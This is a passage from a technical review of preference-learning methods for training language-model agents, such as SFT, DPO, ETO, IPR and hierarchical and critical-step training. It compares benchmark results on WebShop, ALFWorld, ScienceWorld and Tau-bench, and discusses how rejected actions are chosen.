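This is what the mathematics would suggest. Suppose the model always writes one of the two actions and chooses the expert's with probability *p*. SFT raises the logit of the expert's action by 1 − *p*. With rewards of 1 and 0.1, the average policy-gradient update raises it by

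$$p\,(1 - 0.1)(1 - p) = 0.9\,p\,(1-p)$$

Each method lowers the other action's logit by as much as it raises the expert's, so their updates always have the same direction and differ only in size. SFT pushed down a good alternative more than a bad one in the four-action example, but it can't do that with two actions because there is only one alternative.

Supervised choice also differs from ordinary SFT on an agent's actions because the prompt includes the rejected action. Its weak results on WebShop and ScienceWorld therefore can't be due to the model never having seen the alternatives.

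On 400 new pairs from ALFWorld, the model trained only on the choice task picked the expert's action 86.5% of the time when it reasoned first and 80.8% of the time when it had to choose without reasoning. The need to reason before choosing therefore doesn't fully explain the benefit of reasoning. The untrained model picked the expert's action 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, perhaps because it had proposed the alternatives itself. The choice task may have taught the model habits of reasoning that the later stages could build on, but these tests don't establish how.

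The controls compare finished agents, and the later training stages probably hide some of the differences between methods. Before the final reinforcement learning stage, training on the choice task had raised the ScienceWorld score by 11 points, from 21.9 to 32.9. After that stage, the gain was only 4 points. On ALFWorld's familiar tasks, the gain shrank from 4 points to 2.

Extra training also explains some of the gains. An SFT agent's WebShop score rose from 28.0 to 31.4 after three more passes over the expert's actions in place of the choice task. Training on the choice task before SFT gave 32.0, only slightly higher. But on ScienceWorld the extra passes made almost no difference, so the gain there came from the choice task.

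### Human choices in a social simulation

The third study, *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), uses human judgements. It trains agents that act as characters in a simulated town. Each character has a goal, such as hosting or attending a coffee tasting, and knows only some of the event's details. The event succeeds only if the characters meet, talk and pass on information.

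Eight software engineers supervised two or three characters at a time. Whenever a character had to make a decision, GPT-4o wrote three options, and the engineer accepted one or wrote a better one. The engineers saw the same information as the model and judged whether an option was feasible, consistent with what the character knew, and useful for its goal. This produced 57,239 preference pairs. Each decision yields two or three pairs, so the engineers supervised about 28,000 decisions. They wrote the accepted output themselves in about 4% of them.

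Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the accepted outputs. They then trained them further with DPO on the accepted and rejected outputs. To test the agents, they ran ten new events three times each, and two language models scored the results from 1 to 5. The table averages the scores over the three trained models, and its last column gives the scores of characters controlled by people.

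| Measure | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right place | 1.78 | 2.28 | 2.50 | 3.12 |
| Acting at the right time | 1.96 | 2.66 | 2.63 | 3.07 |
| Fulfilling the role | 2.25 | 2.83 | 2.88 | 3.25 |
| Respecting the event's requirements | 2.07 | 2.80 | 2.81 | 3.41 |
| Quality of interactions | 2.01 | 2.53 | 2.61 | 3.09 |

SFT raised the average score by 0.61 points, and DPO added only 0.06. Across the three models and five measures, DPO improved 10 of the 15 scores and lowered the other 5. It improved location and interaction quality for all three models. Gao and colleagues suggest that DPO helps most when several options look plausible but only some fit what the character knows or what is socially appropriate. That would explain these two results, but the other changes are too small and uneven to conclude much from.

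After both training stages, the 14-billion-parameter agents spent 36% of their time coordinating the event, up from 8%. In one example, before training, the host invited no one, another character spread false details, and nobody came. After training, the host invited people, they passed on the invitation, and most participants attended.

The results don't show that SFT is ten times as valuable as DPO. SFT came first and had already taught the models to write the accepted outputs, so DPO could add only what was left. DPO's learning rate was also a tenth of SFT's. No arm was trained with DPO alone, so we can't tell how much DPO could have achieved from the start.

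Almost 40% of the DPO pairs concern ratings of how important a memory is, rather than the characters' actions. These ratings affect what a character later remembers. When Gao and colleagues improved only the ratings, the average score of the three open models rose by just 0.01. The rating pairs may therefore have done little to improve behaviour.

### Who wrote the selected actions

SFT gave a smaller gain than DPO for the searching agents but a much larger gain than DPO in the simulation. One likely reason is that the selected actions came from different sources. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the agent's base model had written the candidates, so SFT could only make it repeat its better actions more often. In the simulation, GPT-4o had written most of the accepted outputs, so SFT could also teach the smaller models to produce outputs they would rarely have written themselves.

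The scores fit this explanation. Averaged over the five measures, GPT-4o scored 2.70 in the simulation, and the three models scored 2.67, 2.49 and 2.71 after SFT. Two of them roughly matched GPT-4o, whose outputs they were copying. Much of their improvement might have come from imitating GPT-4o, regardless of which of its options the engineers chose.

Alongside SFT on the action the judge selected, researchers could fine-tune another copy of the model on a randomly chosen candidate from the same set. Comparing these two models would show how much the judge's choice helps, and comparing SFT on the selected action with DPO would show how much adding the rejected action helps.

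Such an experiment would also need suitable settings for each method and repeated training runs. The chat models of Liu, Liu and Cohan changed greatly with DPO's β, so results at a single value may reflect that value more than DPO itself. If scores vary randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a true difference of two points 80% of the time takes about 16 runs per method.

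Even when the labels stay the same, task scores alone would not show why an agent improved. It might take the selected action more often, avoid the worst actions, or have learned to format its answers. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure the probabilities of the selected and rejected actions in the same states before and after training.

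## Which rejected action to train against

A preference pair trains the agent against one action, so its value depends on which action is rejected. Developers usually already have the preferred action, from a judge or an expert's run, but they have to find the rejected one.

### Where rejected actions come from

The simplest choice is a random action, such as a call to any other tool that the environment allows. Developers can also use another model's mistakes, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes for web agents. A checker passes or fails every step in a set of runs by the model Claude. For example, it fails a step that sets a priority field to Low when the goal calls for High. Developers then pair a step that passed with a step that failed on the same page in another attempt. The failed steps are real mistakes, but a smaller model trained on the pairs may make different mistakes from Claude's.

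The other source is the agent itself. Developers can sample rejected actions once from the starting policy, as *Agentic Critical Training* does, or sample new ones from the current policy as it changes. They can then pick one of these samples at random or pick the mistake the agent is most likely to make.

The four-action example shows what makes a rejected action useful. A is the precise query, B the vaguer one, C the repeated search and D the guess. As in the policy gradient, a small change to an action's logit changes the expected result in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. Lowering a logit therefore helps most when the action is common and much worse than the agent's average. The table pairs A with each alternative and with E, an absurd query that never succeeds and that the agent almost never writes. One step raises A's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected action's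 logit by 1. The expected result starts at 0.65.

| Rejected action | Probability | Advantage | Expected result after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: vaguer query | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.69 |
| C: repeated search | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| D: guess | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.72 |
| E: absurd query | almost 0 | −0.65 | 0.70 |

C is the best action to train against because the agent repeats searches more often than it guesses, even though D and E are worse actions. Training against E adds nothing to the benefit of making A more likely, and training against B reduces that benefit.

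### Mistakes the agent would never make

Rejecting an improbable action can also do harm. Suppose that at some point in the rejected text, the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 70%, 29.9% and 0.1%, and the text contains the third. A training step that lowers this token's log probability reduces its logit by 0.999 and raises the other two logits by 0.70 and 0.299, in proportion to their probabilities. The rejected token falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, which makes no practical difference, but the most likely token rises from 70% to 78% although nobody judged it to be good. If the rejected text had contained the most likely token instead, the step would have reduced that token's logit by only 0.30, and most of the freed probability would have gone to the second token.

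Researchers call this concentration of probability on already likely outputs the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO's shrinking weight on these examples is often not enough to stop training from lowering their probability further.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the effect in a chat model with 410 million parameters. DPO lowered the log probability of rejected responses by 26.4, but it also lowered that of unrelated responses by 27.6 and that of preferred responses by 11.9, which made the preferred responses about 150,000 times less likely. They then reduced the weight of the rejected response whenever its tokens had become improbable. With this change, the log probability of preferred responses rose by 1.2 and that of unrelated responses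 fell by only 1.4, while the margin between preferred and rejected responses still grew by 8.5, compared with 14.5 under ordinary DPO. Much of the original margin had therefore come from lowering the probability of text that the model was already unlikely to write.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that sampling the rejected response from the model reduces this problem, because the model tends to assign high probability to its own samples. For rejected responses from elsewhere, the paper proposes extending the supervised data to make them more probable before DPO begins. This reduced squeezing in the paper's own tests, but in Mouiche and Bahi's test, the probability of the preferred responses fell just as much with this remedy as without it.

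### Alternatives that are just as good

An expert's run shows one action per state, but other actions may also work. For example, an agent can often word a query differently or look up the same fact with another tool. If the alternative works equally well, training against it teaches the agent nothing useful about that state and may make it less likely to use a good action elsewhere.

*PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at Nvidia and UC Berkeley, offers some evidence on how much this matters. They trained a 30-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning on single actions in states from expert runs. When the agent was rewarded only for copying the expert's action exactly, it scored 57.3% on τ²-bench, a successor to Tau-bench, slightly below the 58.4% of SFT on the same data. When a checker also rewarded different actions that served the same purpose, it scored 59.7%. Such a checker can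 compare normalised text, apply a task-specific rule or use a language model, depending on the task.

The researchers then restricted training to difficult states where the agent's samples included both successes and failures, and the score rose to 63.8%. In 71% of randomly chosen states, the samples had all succeeded or all failed, so they provided no signal. The scores are reported without any measure of spread, so differences of one or two points could be noise. If the differences are real, choosing the right states helped more than recognising equivalent actions.

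Crediting equivalent actions also doesn't teach the agent to prefer one over another. *PivotRL* proves that, when training penalizes moving away from the reference policy, the best policy raises the probabilities of all acceptable actions and keeps their ratios the same. If the checker accepted both A and B, B would not be penalized, but the agent would still choose B more often than A, as it did at the start, even though the judge slightly preferred A.

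### Agentic-DPO step by step

Chen and Yuille designed Agentic-DPO to train against the agent's likeliest mistake without running the environment. It needs only expert runs and works as follows:

1. Train the agent on the expert's actions with SFT, then freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. At each state in a batch of expert steps, have the current agent write four candidates for the next action. None of them is executed.
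3. Discard candidates that a program cannot parse and those equivalent to the expert's action. If nothing remains, skip the state for this round.
4. Choose the remaining candidate to which the agent gives the highest probability. This is the rejected action.
5. Train on the pairs with DPO, plus an SFT term that keeps raising the expert's action.
6. Sample new candidates from the updated agent and repeat, for five rounds in the main experiments.

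Skipping states where all four sampled actions match the expert's focuses training on states where the agent still goes wrong. The rule skips 66% of the states where the agent writes the expert's action 90% of the time, but only 6% of those where it does so half the time.

The filter in step 3 treats two actions as equivalent only if they call the same tool with the same arguments, after a program removes differences such as argument order. This works well when the argument is an order number. For a search agent, however, "Andrew Wood singer biography" and "Andrew Wood bands before Mother Love Bone" are different arguments, so the filter keeps B, which usually becomes the rejected action because it is the most likely alternative. The rule selects for high probability without estimating the advantage.

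### The decision and how it is written

An action combines a decision with a way of writing it down. Suppose a customer-service agent should look up a customer by name and postcode. The tool for this is named `find_user_id_by_name_zip` in one system and might be named `lookup_customer_by_name_zip` in another. The call must come after the word "Action:" in some systems and between special tags in others. The decision is the same in all of them, but DPO compares the probabilities of the written text.

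Chen and Yuille describe the log probability of an action as roughly a sum of two scores, *G* for the decision *u* and *H* for its form in format φ. The difference between the preferred and rejected actions is then

$$\big[G(u^+) - G(u^-)\big] + \big[H(\phi, u^+) - H(\phi, u^-)\big]$$

Training can widen this difference by changing either bracketed term. An agent might learn that text beginning with "find_user" is good without learning when to look up a customer.

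To fix this, they write each pair in four formats, combining two ways of laying out a call with two sets of tool names, and change the tool descriptions in the prompt to match. Both actions in a pair always use the same format. If the effects of format differ between versions and roughly cancel out, the remaining training signal concerns the decision.

Real models may not split so neatly into two scores. The four formats also differ only in layout and names, while the wording of the arguments stays the same. A search agent's decision lies mostly in the wording of its query, so this remedy would do little to separate a good choice of topic from a familiar phrase.

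### What the experiments found

Chen and Yuille tested the method on three benchmarks. StableToolBench tests tool calls, and Mind2Web tests clicks and typing on recorded websites. Both score single steps against the recorded action, so avoiding a good alternative action doesn't lower an agent's score. Tau-bench's retail tasks measure whether the agent completes the customer's request. The table gives percentages with standard deviations over three training runs.

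| Benchmark and model size | SFT | SFT with extra formats | GRPO | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, 2B | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 85.0 ± 2.9 | 90.9 ± 1.3 |
| Tau-bench retail, 9B | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 41.4 ± 3.5 |
| Mind2Web, 9B | 45.6 ± 2.4 | 52.4 ± 2.1 | not run | 64.4 ± 1.2 |

On Tau-bench, Agentic-DPO's success rate was nearly double that of SFT. Its 1.4-point lead over GRPO is well within the noise. It led GRPO by 3.1 points with both the 2B and 4B models, which is somewhat better evidence of a small advantage.

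On StableToolBench, the extra formats alone account for 26.3 of the 33.8 points (78%) that Agentic-DPO gained over SFT. On Tau-bench, they account for only 2.1 of 19.7 points. However, Agentic-DPO without the extra formats still reached 88.0 ± 1.4% on StableToolBench. Either change by itself recovers most of the gain there, so the two probably correct much the same weakness in the SFT agent, and the gain can't be divided into a fixed share for each.

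The extra formats matter more when the prompt changes. Chen and Yuille altered the StableToolBench prompts, for example by renaming arguments or adding irrelevant tools. The full method scored 85.5% on these, compared with 76.6% without the extra formats. The result for SFT with the extra formats is less clear. It scored 81.1% in the main results, but a breakdown by type of alteration, for the same model and level of difficulty, averages about 61%, with standard deviations above 20 points. One or more training runs may have failed badly.

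Removing parts of the method from the 2B agent shows what the preference loss can't do alone:

| Version | StableToolBench |
|---|---|
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 ± 1.3 |
| Without the extra formats | 88.0 ± 1.4 |
| Without the SFT term during preference training | 72.5 ± 4.2 |
| Without the supervised warm-up | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Without the warm-up, the agent never learned to write a call that the program could parse. Without the SFT term, it scored about 11 points lower than the agent trained only with SFT on the extra formats. The shortfall was about 10 points for a second model, Gemma3-4B. DPO on the agent's most likely mistakes seems to have damaged a good starting policy when there was no SFT term to keep the expert's action probable. This is to be expected, because the DPO loss can improve even when both actions become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

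The benefit of extra samples levelled off at two to four per state, and the four-action example suggests why. With one sample, B is the rejected action in 57% of usable pairs, and 30% of attempts give no pair because the agent wrote A. With four samples, B is the rejected action in 88% of pairs and almost every attempt gives a pair, so more samples would add little.

In Chen and Yuille's algorithm, the SFT term trains on the same batches as the preference term, and those batches leave out states where every usable sample matched the expert. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra supervised training in difficult states and not from the rejected actions. The preference term's small gradient at the start and the gain from choosing states in *PivotRL* both make this plausible. Running SFT alone on the remaining states would test it, but that comparison is missing.

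### Cost and unfamiliar states

On Tau-bench with the 9B model, an Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, mainly because the model had to process two actions instead of one. A GRPO step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step because it required running whole new conversations.

Agentic-DPO samples the agent's mistakes but never follows them, so it never trains in the states they lead to. If the agent looks up the wrong customer, the expert's runs may contain no example of noticing the error and starting again. DAgger would cover such states, but it needs an expert who can be asked what to do in them.

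Chen and Yuille offer a partial remedy. In some training examples, they insert a wrong tool call and its error message into the history just before an expert step, and the agent has to choose the expert's action anyway. This teaches it to carry on after a failed call. But the inserted call changes nothing in the environment, whereas a real mistake may, for example, cancel the wrong order.

### Whether to sample from the current agent

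In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues made an influential early case for training on the model's own samples. They compared sampling from the current policy with using fixed data, and pushing bad responses down with only raising good ones. Sampling from the current policy and pushing bad responses down both helped, and combining them helped most. In one test, where the best responses were very short and the starting model rarely wrote them, DPO on fresh samples learned faster and produced a better model than DPO on fixed pairs. In another, where the best responses had the length the model already favoured, all the methods did about equally well. These results suggest that rejected actions should matter most for a weak agent that seldom takes the expert's action.

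The strongest evidence against this view comes from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which considers fixed preferred responses and rejected responses drawn at random from the current policy. For small β, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

This means DPO matches SFT at later updates as well as the first, as long as developers keep drawing new samples. The method then amounts to SFT with a weak pull towards the reference policy. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter chat model on two datasets, this form of DPO won 19.0% and 37.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, while further SFT on the preferred responses won 18.7% and 35.8%.

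The quality of the rejected response also mattered less than that of the preferred one. On the larger dataset, training with the best available response as preferred and the worst as rejected gave a win rate of 36.5%. Rejecting the second-best response instead of the worst lowered the win rate to 33.6%, while preferring a low-quality response instead of the best lowered it to 25.8%.

These results suggest that fresh sampling alone would add little to SFT when the preferred actions are fixed. They do not rule out a benefit from Agentic-DPO's rule, which picks the most likely mistake rather than a random sample. Training against rejected actions may also help more in tool use than in chat, because a call with the wrong order number has no value, while a mediocre answer to a general question still has some.

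Models also differ in how much they benefit from training on their own samples. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three chat models with DPO on either fixed pairs from other models or pairs of their own responses. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Fixed pairs | Own responses |
|---|---|---|
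| Llama-3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

But after a first round on fixed pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more fixed pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples from other sources and benefits from its own samples later. Agentic-DPO's warm-up follows the same order. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, though, both responses in a pair came from the model, so a weak model might have had no good response to learn from. An agent that trains on an expert's actions doesn't have that problem, even if all the rejected actions are its own.

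Careful selection may not be worthwhile once developers sample from the current model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs from an active method, which selects the prompts where the model is most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. The active method didn't consistently improve win rate and took about 20 times as long per update, though it prevented some training runs of one small model from collapsing. This is only indirect evidence about Agentic-DPO, because the active method selects for a large difference in reward rather than for the most likely mistake.

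Chen and Yuille's own results suggest that fresh samples matter less for larger agents. On StableToolBench, the 2B agent improved over several rounds before it began to overfit, but the 9B agent reached its best score after one round, in which all the rejected actions came from the agent as it was after the warm-up. Kim and colleagues argue for renewing the samples to bring in responses missing from the data, but a larger agent may make fewer new mistakes. To settle whether fresh samples help agents, researchers would need to keep the expert states and preferred actions fixed and change only the source of the rejected actions.

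## Comparing whole runs, stretches or single steps

A preference pair doesn't have to consist of two single actions. Developers can also compare two complete runs of a task, or two stretches of several actions that begin in the same state. The DPO loss keeps its form, but the margin becomes a sum over the steps of each run:

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+_t \mid s^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+_t \mid s^+_t)} - \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)}\right]$$

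Every step has the same weight in this sum, so training pushes down the probability of every action in the failed run, including the good ones, except where the two runs share a beginning. If both open with identical actions and observations, the terms for those steps cancel, as shared opening words do in a pair of actions.

### What final results reveal about one step

Suppose two runs reach the state in the four-action example. The agent takes the precise query A in one and the guess D in the other, then finishes both. In 56% of such pairs (0.80 × 0.70), the run with A succeeds and the run with D fails. The reverse happens in 6%. If the agent takes the vaguer query B instead of D, the run with A succeeds and the run with B fails in 20% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 15%.

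The differences, 50 percentage points between A and D and 5 between A and B, equal the gaps between the action values. Averaged over many pairs, training on final results therefore separates A from D ten times as strongly as it separates A from B, whereas a judge who always prefers A treats both comparisons alike. But it takes roughly 550 pairs before the expected difference between A and B is twice its standard error, compared with about six pairs for A and D.

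Training on any single pair can also penalize the wrong step. Of the failed runs that pass through this state, 46% took A or B here and went wrong later.

### Failed runs against expert runs

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin et al., 2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which later papers often use as a baseline. An agent trained by SFT on expert runs attempts each training task once. If its run and the expert's earn different rewards, the two become a pair for DPO. Developers can repeat the cycle with the updated agent.

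The table gives the average first update in the four-action example, in units of β/2, for pairs of runs that separate in this state.

| Pair | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against a random sample | +0.70 | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| A against the action from a failed run | +0.83 | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.20 |
| Action from a successful run against one from a failed run, both by the agent | +0.20 | +0.18 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

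The middle row corresponds to ETO with an expert who always takes A. The repeated search C now falls more than B because C leads to failure more often, even though B is twice as common. When the agent supplies both runs, B rises almost as much as A, and the update has the same direction as the policy gradient with true action values.

With Llama-2-7B, ETO raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. Further rounds lowered performance, and on ALFWorld the second and third rounds left the agent below its SFT starting point.

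Song and colleagues also tried training on pairs of single actions on WebShop. The agent followed the expert's run up to some step, then took its own action and finished the task. They used the final reward to judge which action was better. With ETO's settings, the score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β raised it to 62.8, still slightly below SFT.

This is weak evidence against single-step comparison. One run is a poor test of an action, because a good action counts as a mistake whenever the agent makes a later error. The loss also lacked the SFT term, which turned out to be necessary in Agentic-DPO.

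### Runs of different lengths

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO's derivation does not hold over several turns. The normalising sum *Z*(*s*) cancels only if both actions are taken in the same state, and the two runs no longer share a state after they first differ.

The objection matters less in predictable environments. If the same action in the same state always has the same effect, then *Q*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*) equals *V*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>). The equation behind the progress advantage then implies that the log ratios of the best policy, multiplied by β, add up to the final result minus the value of the starting state. Both runs start from the same state, so that value cancels when the runs are compared, even if they differ in length. When chance affects what the agent sees next, as in a conversation,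 the sum also depends on luck in each run.

The DMPO method replaces the penalty on changes in the policy with one on changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This makes *Z* a constant, but a longer run still contains more copies of it, so DMPO also normalises by length. The resulting DPO loss gives later steps less weight, depending on a discount factor γ.

The paper gives the weight of step *t* in a run of *T* steps, counting from zero, as (1 − γ<sup>*T*−*t*</sup>)/(1 − γ<sup>*T*</sup>). Deriving the weight from the paper's sums gives (γ<sup>*t*</sup> − γ<sup>*T*</sup>)/(1 − γ<sup>*T*</sup>) instead. For the sixth of ten steps with γ = 0.5, the printed weight is 0.97 and the derived one is 0.03. Only the derived formula fits the claim that a smaller γ reduces the influence of late steps. If the experiments used the printed formula, the paper's explanation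 of its best settings is backwards.

DMPO beat ETO by 0.003 on WebShop, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.039 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. Shi and colleagues got larger gains by removing failed runs full of repeated actions or meaningless words, which raised DMPO's scores on these two benchmarks by 0.035 and 0.105.

### Branching from the expert's run

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents IPR, a method for finding the step where an agent goes wrong. The agent follows an expert run for the first *t* − 1 steps and then continues alone. A fixed copy of the SFT agent completes the task five times after the expert's action at step *t* and five times after the agent's, and the average result for each action is its step reward. IPR keeps the expert's and agent's continuations from step *t* as a preference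 pair if the expert's action scores higher by more than a threshold (0.5 on ALFWorld, 0.01 on WebShop) and the agent's run ends with a lower reward than the expert's.

Training then combines three losses: DPO on whole runs, "step-level" DPO, and SFT on the better run. The name "step-level" is misleading, because each pair contrasts everything from step *t* onward. The step rewards determine where the two runs separate, but the loss penalizes every action in the agent's run from there on. If the agent makes a poor search and then recovers with a good one, training lowers the probability of both searches.

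The table gives average rewards, multiplied by 100, for Llama-2-7B. In InterCode-SQL, the agent answers questions by querying a database. Step-PPO uses the step rewards in reinforcement learning.

| Method | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
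| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 69.4 |

On WebShop, IPR's score fell to 66.4 without the step-level loss and to 70.2 without the whole-run loss, so the step-level pairs, which separate at a known mistake, contributed more. Removing the SFT term lowered scores the most, especially on InterCode-SQL, where the score fell from 61.3 to 31.7.

Xiong and colleagues checked the step rewards against hand-written scores for WebShop pages. After a threshold of 0.35 removed the closest pairs of actions, the two measures agreed on the better action in up to 82% of the remaining pairs. IPR took about three times as long to train as ETO. A reward model trained on 70,000 scored actions can replace the rollouts, but IPR then scored 68.9 on WebShop, losing more than half of its gain over ETO.

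### Stretches of several actions

Some actions are useful only in combination. To fetch an apple, a household agent must go to the fridge, open it and take the apple out. Gao and colleagues argue in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* that rewarding any one of these actions alone cannot reflect the value of all three together.

An action value includes later effects, but these depend on how the current agent would act afterwards. Suppose the task succeeds 90% of the time once the agent holds the apple, and the agent takes each remaining correct action with probability 0.3. If every other route fails, the action value is only 0.08 for going to the fridge, 0.27 for opening it and 0.90 for taking the apple. The gap between the first action and an alternative is therefore 0.08, while the gap between the whole sequence and a failed one is 0.90.

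Hierarchical preference learning (HPL) divides each expert run into groups of actions. For every group, the SFT agent writes an alternative of the same length from the same state, and HPL estimates the value of each from five rollouts. Training uses these pairs together with SFT, whole-run pairs and IPR's step-level pairs. It starts with pairs of short groups whose values differ greatly, then adds longer groups and pairs with closer values.

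They averaged scores over ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, with spreads over three random seeds:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.0 ± 0.4 | 60.9 ± 0.7 |
| ETO | 55.4 ± 0.9 | 63.5 ± 0.5 |
| IPR | 55.5 ± 0.8 | 63.8 ± 0.7 |
| HPL, three equal groups per run | 58.5 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 0.4 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 66.3 ± 0.5 |
| HPL, a new group where the agent is uncertain | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 0.4 |
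| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 ± 0.6 | 67.3 ± 0.5 |

Groups that follow the meaning of the task did best with both models, but even groups cut at arbitrary points beat ETO and IPR. Removing the group-level loss lowered performance more than removing either of the other preference losses.

The order of training explains much of HPL's lead. In a separate set of results for the 7B model, training on all the groups from the start scored 65.3, compared with 67.8 for the full schedule. HPL also uses more data than its rivals. On ALFWorld, whole-run pairs took about 30,000 model calls, group-level pairs about 200,000 and step-level pairs about 750,000, and HPL needs all three. A fairer test would give IPR the extra calls too.

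The paper also gives a theorem that comparing groups greatly reduces variance but adds a small bias. However, the theorem requires very long groups. With γ = 0.9, an allowed bias of 0.1 and the paper's β of 0.3, its formula gives 39 actions, more than the 30 turns that ALFWorld allows, so it doesn't explain why groups of three work. An average of five rollouts is also no less noisy after a group than after one action. A better explanation is that groups differ more in value than single actions do, as in the apple example.

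*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares lengths more cleanly, using agents that negotiate and cooperate in conversation. GPT-4o finds a turn where the agent erred, and the agent continues the conversation from that point five times. GPT-4o then picks the segment that made the best continuation better than the original. Training contrasts this segment with one of equal length from the original conversation. Equal lengths also remove the leftover *Z* terms that DMPO handles by normalising.

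An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.16 across the goal and relationship scores after SFT on expert conversations. DPO on only the first differing turn of the SDPO pairs raised this average to 5.34, while DPO on the full segments raised it to 5.63. Further SFT on the better conversations alone gave 5.17, so nearly all of the improvement came from contrasting them with the worse ones. ETO scored 5.45, but it sampled new conversations from the beginning, so a better score in its pairs may come from a more agreeable partner.

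Each score comes from a single test run, though segments also did best with a second model. *DynSess* (2026), which trains role-playing agents, also compares segments that follow the same beginning, on the grounds that pairs of single turns fail "to capture long-horizon behaviors".

### Training only on decisive steps

Many steps in a run hardly affect the result. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, train only on steps where a different action turned failure into success. Their method, CSO, works backwards from the agent's failed runs:

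1. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes five alternative actions.
2. The same model scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores low and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
3. The agent takes each high-scoring alternative and finishes the task itself.
4. If it succeeds, the alternative and the original action form a DPO pair.

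The agent must finish the task on its own, which rules out brilliant first moves that it can't follow up.

An 8-billion-parameter agent was tested on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. Step-DPO trains on preference pairs at every step. It uses the same scoring model but does not check the results.

| Method | GAIA | XBench |
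|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.9 | 23 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22 |
| Step-DPO | 38.9 | 25 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29 |

The paper reports these gains over SFT as 37% and 26%, or about 14 more correct answers on GAIA and six on XBench. CSO answered about five more GAIA questions correctly than IPR. A score on 103 questions has a standard error of about five points, so CSO's advantage over SFT is much better established than its advantage over IPR.

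Li and colleagues say that CSO supervises only 16% of the steps. However, 16% is also the share of the scoring model's selected pairs that remained after verification (671 of 4,126), so the share of all steps may be smaller. Training on all 4,126 pairs gave only 43.6 on GAIA. Verifying alternatives without the scoring model gave 48.5 with 1,967 pairs, which suggests that checking results improves the data while the scoring model mainly saves work. To build its data, CSO used 19% more tokens than Step-DPO, and ETO used 50% more.

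However, CSO calls a step "verified" after one success, which is weak evidence. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time from some state, whichever action it takes there. If it tries five alternatives, at least one will succeed 67% of the time, and CSO could record a decisive step where there is none.

*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by sampling several actions in one state and letting the agent finish the run several times after each. This separates the variance in results into a part due to the action and a part due to what happens afterwards. In the four-action example, the total variance is 0.228, of which the choice of action accounts for only 0.036. A state where some runs succeed and others fail may therefore offer little to learn.

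They applied the test to tasks in which a tool is missing at first and becomes available one turn later, so the agent should wait and then call it. The action accounted for more variance in the later turn (0.027) than in the earlier one (0.010). Reinforcement learning on the later turn alone raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, averaged over four training runs, while training on the earlier turn lowered it to 9.5%. SFT on the later turn left the agent six points below its starting score because it learned to call tools even when it should have waited.

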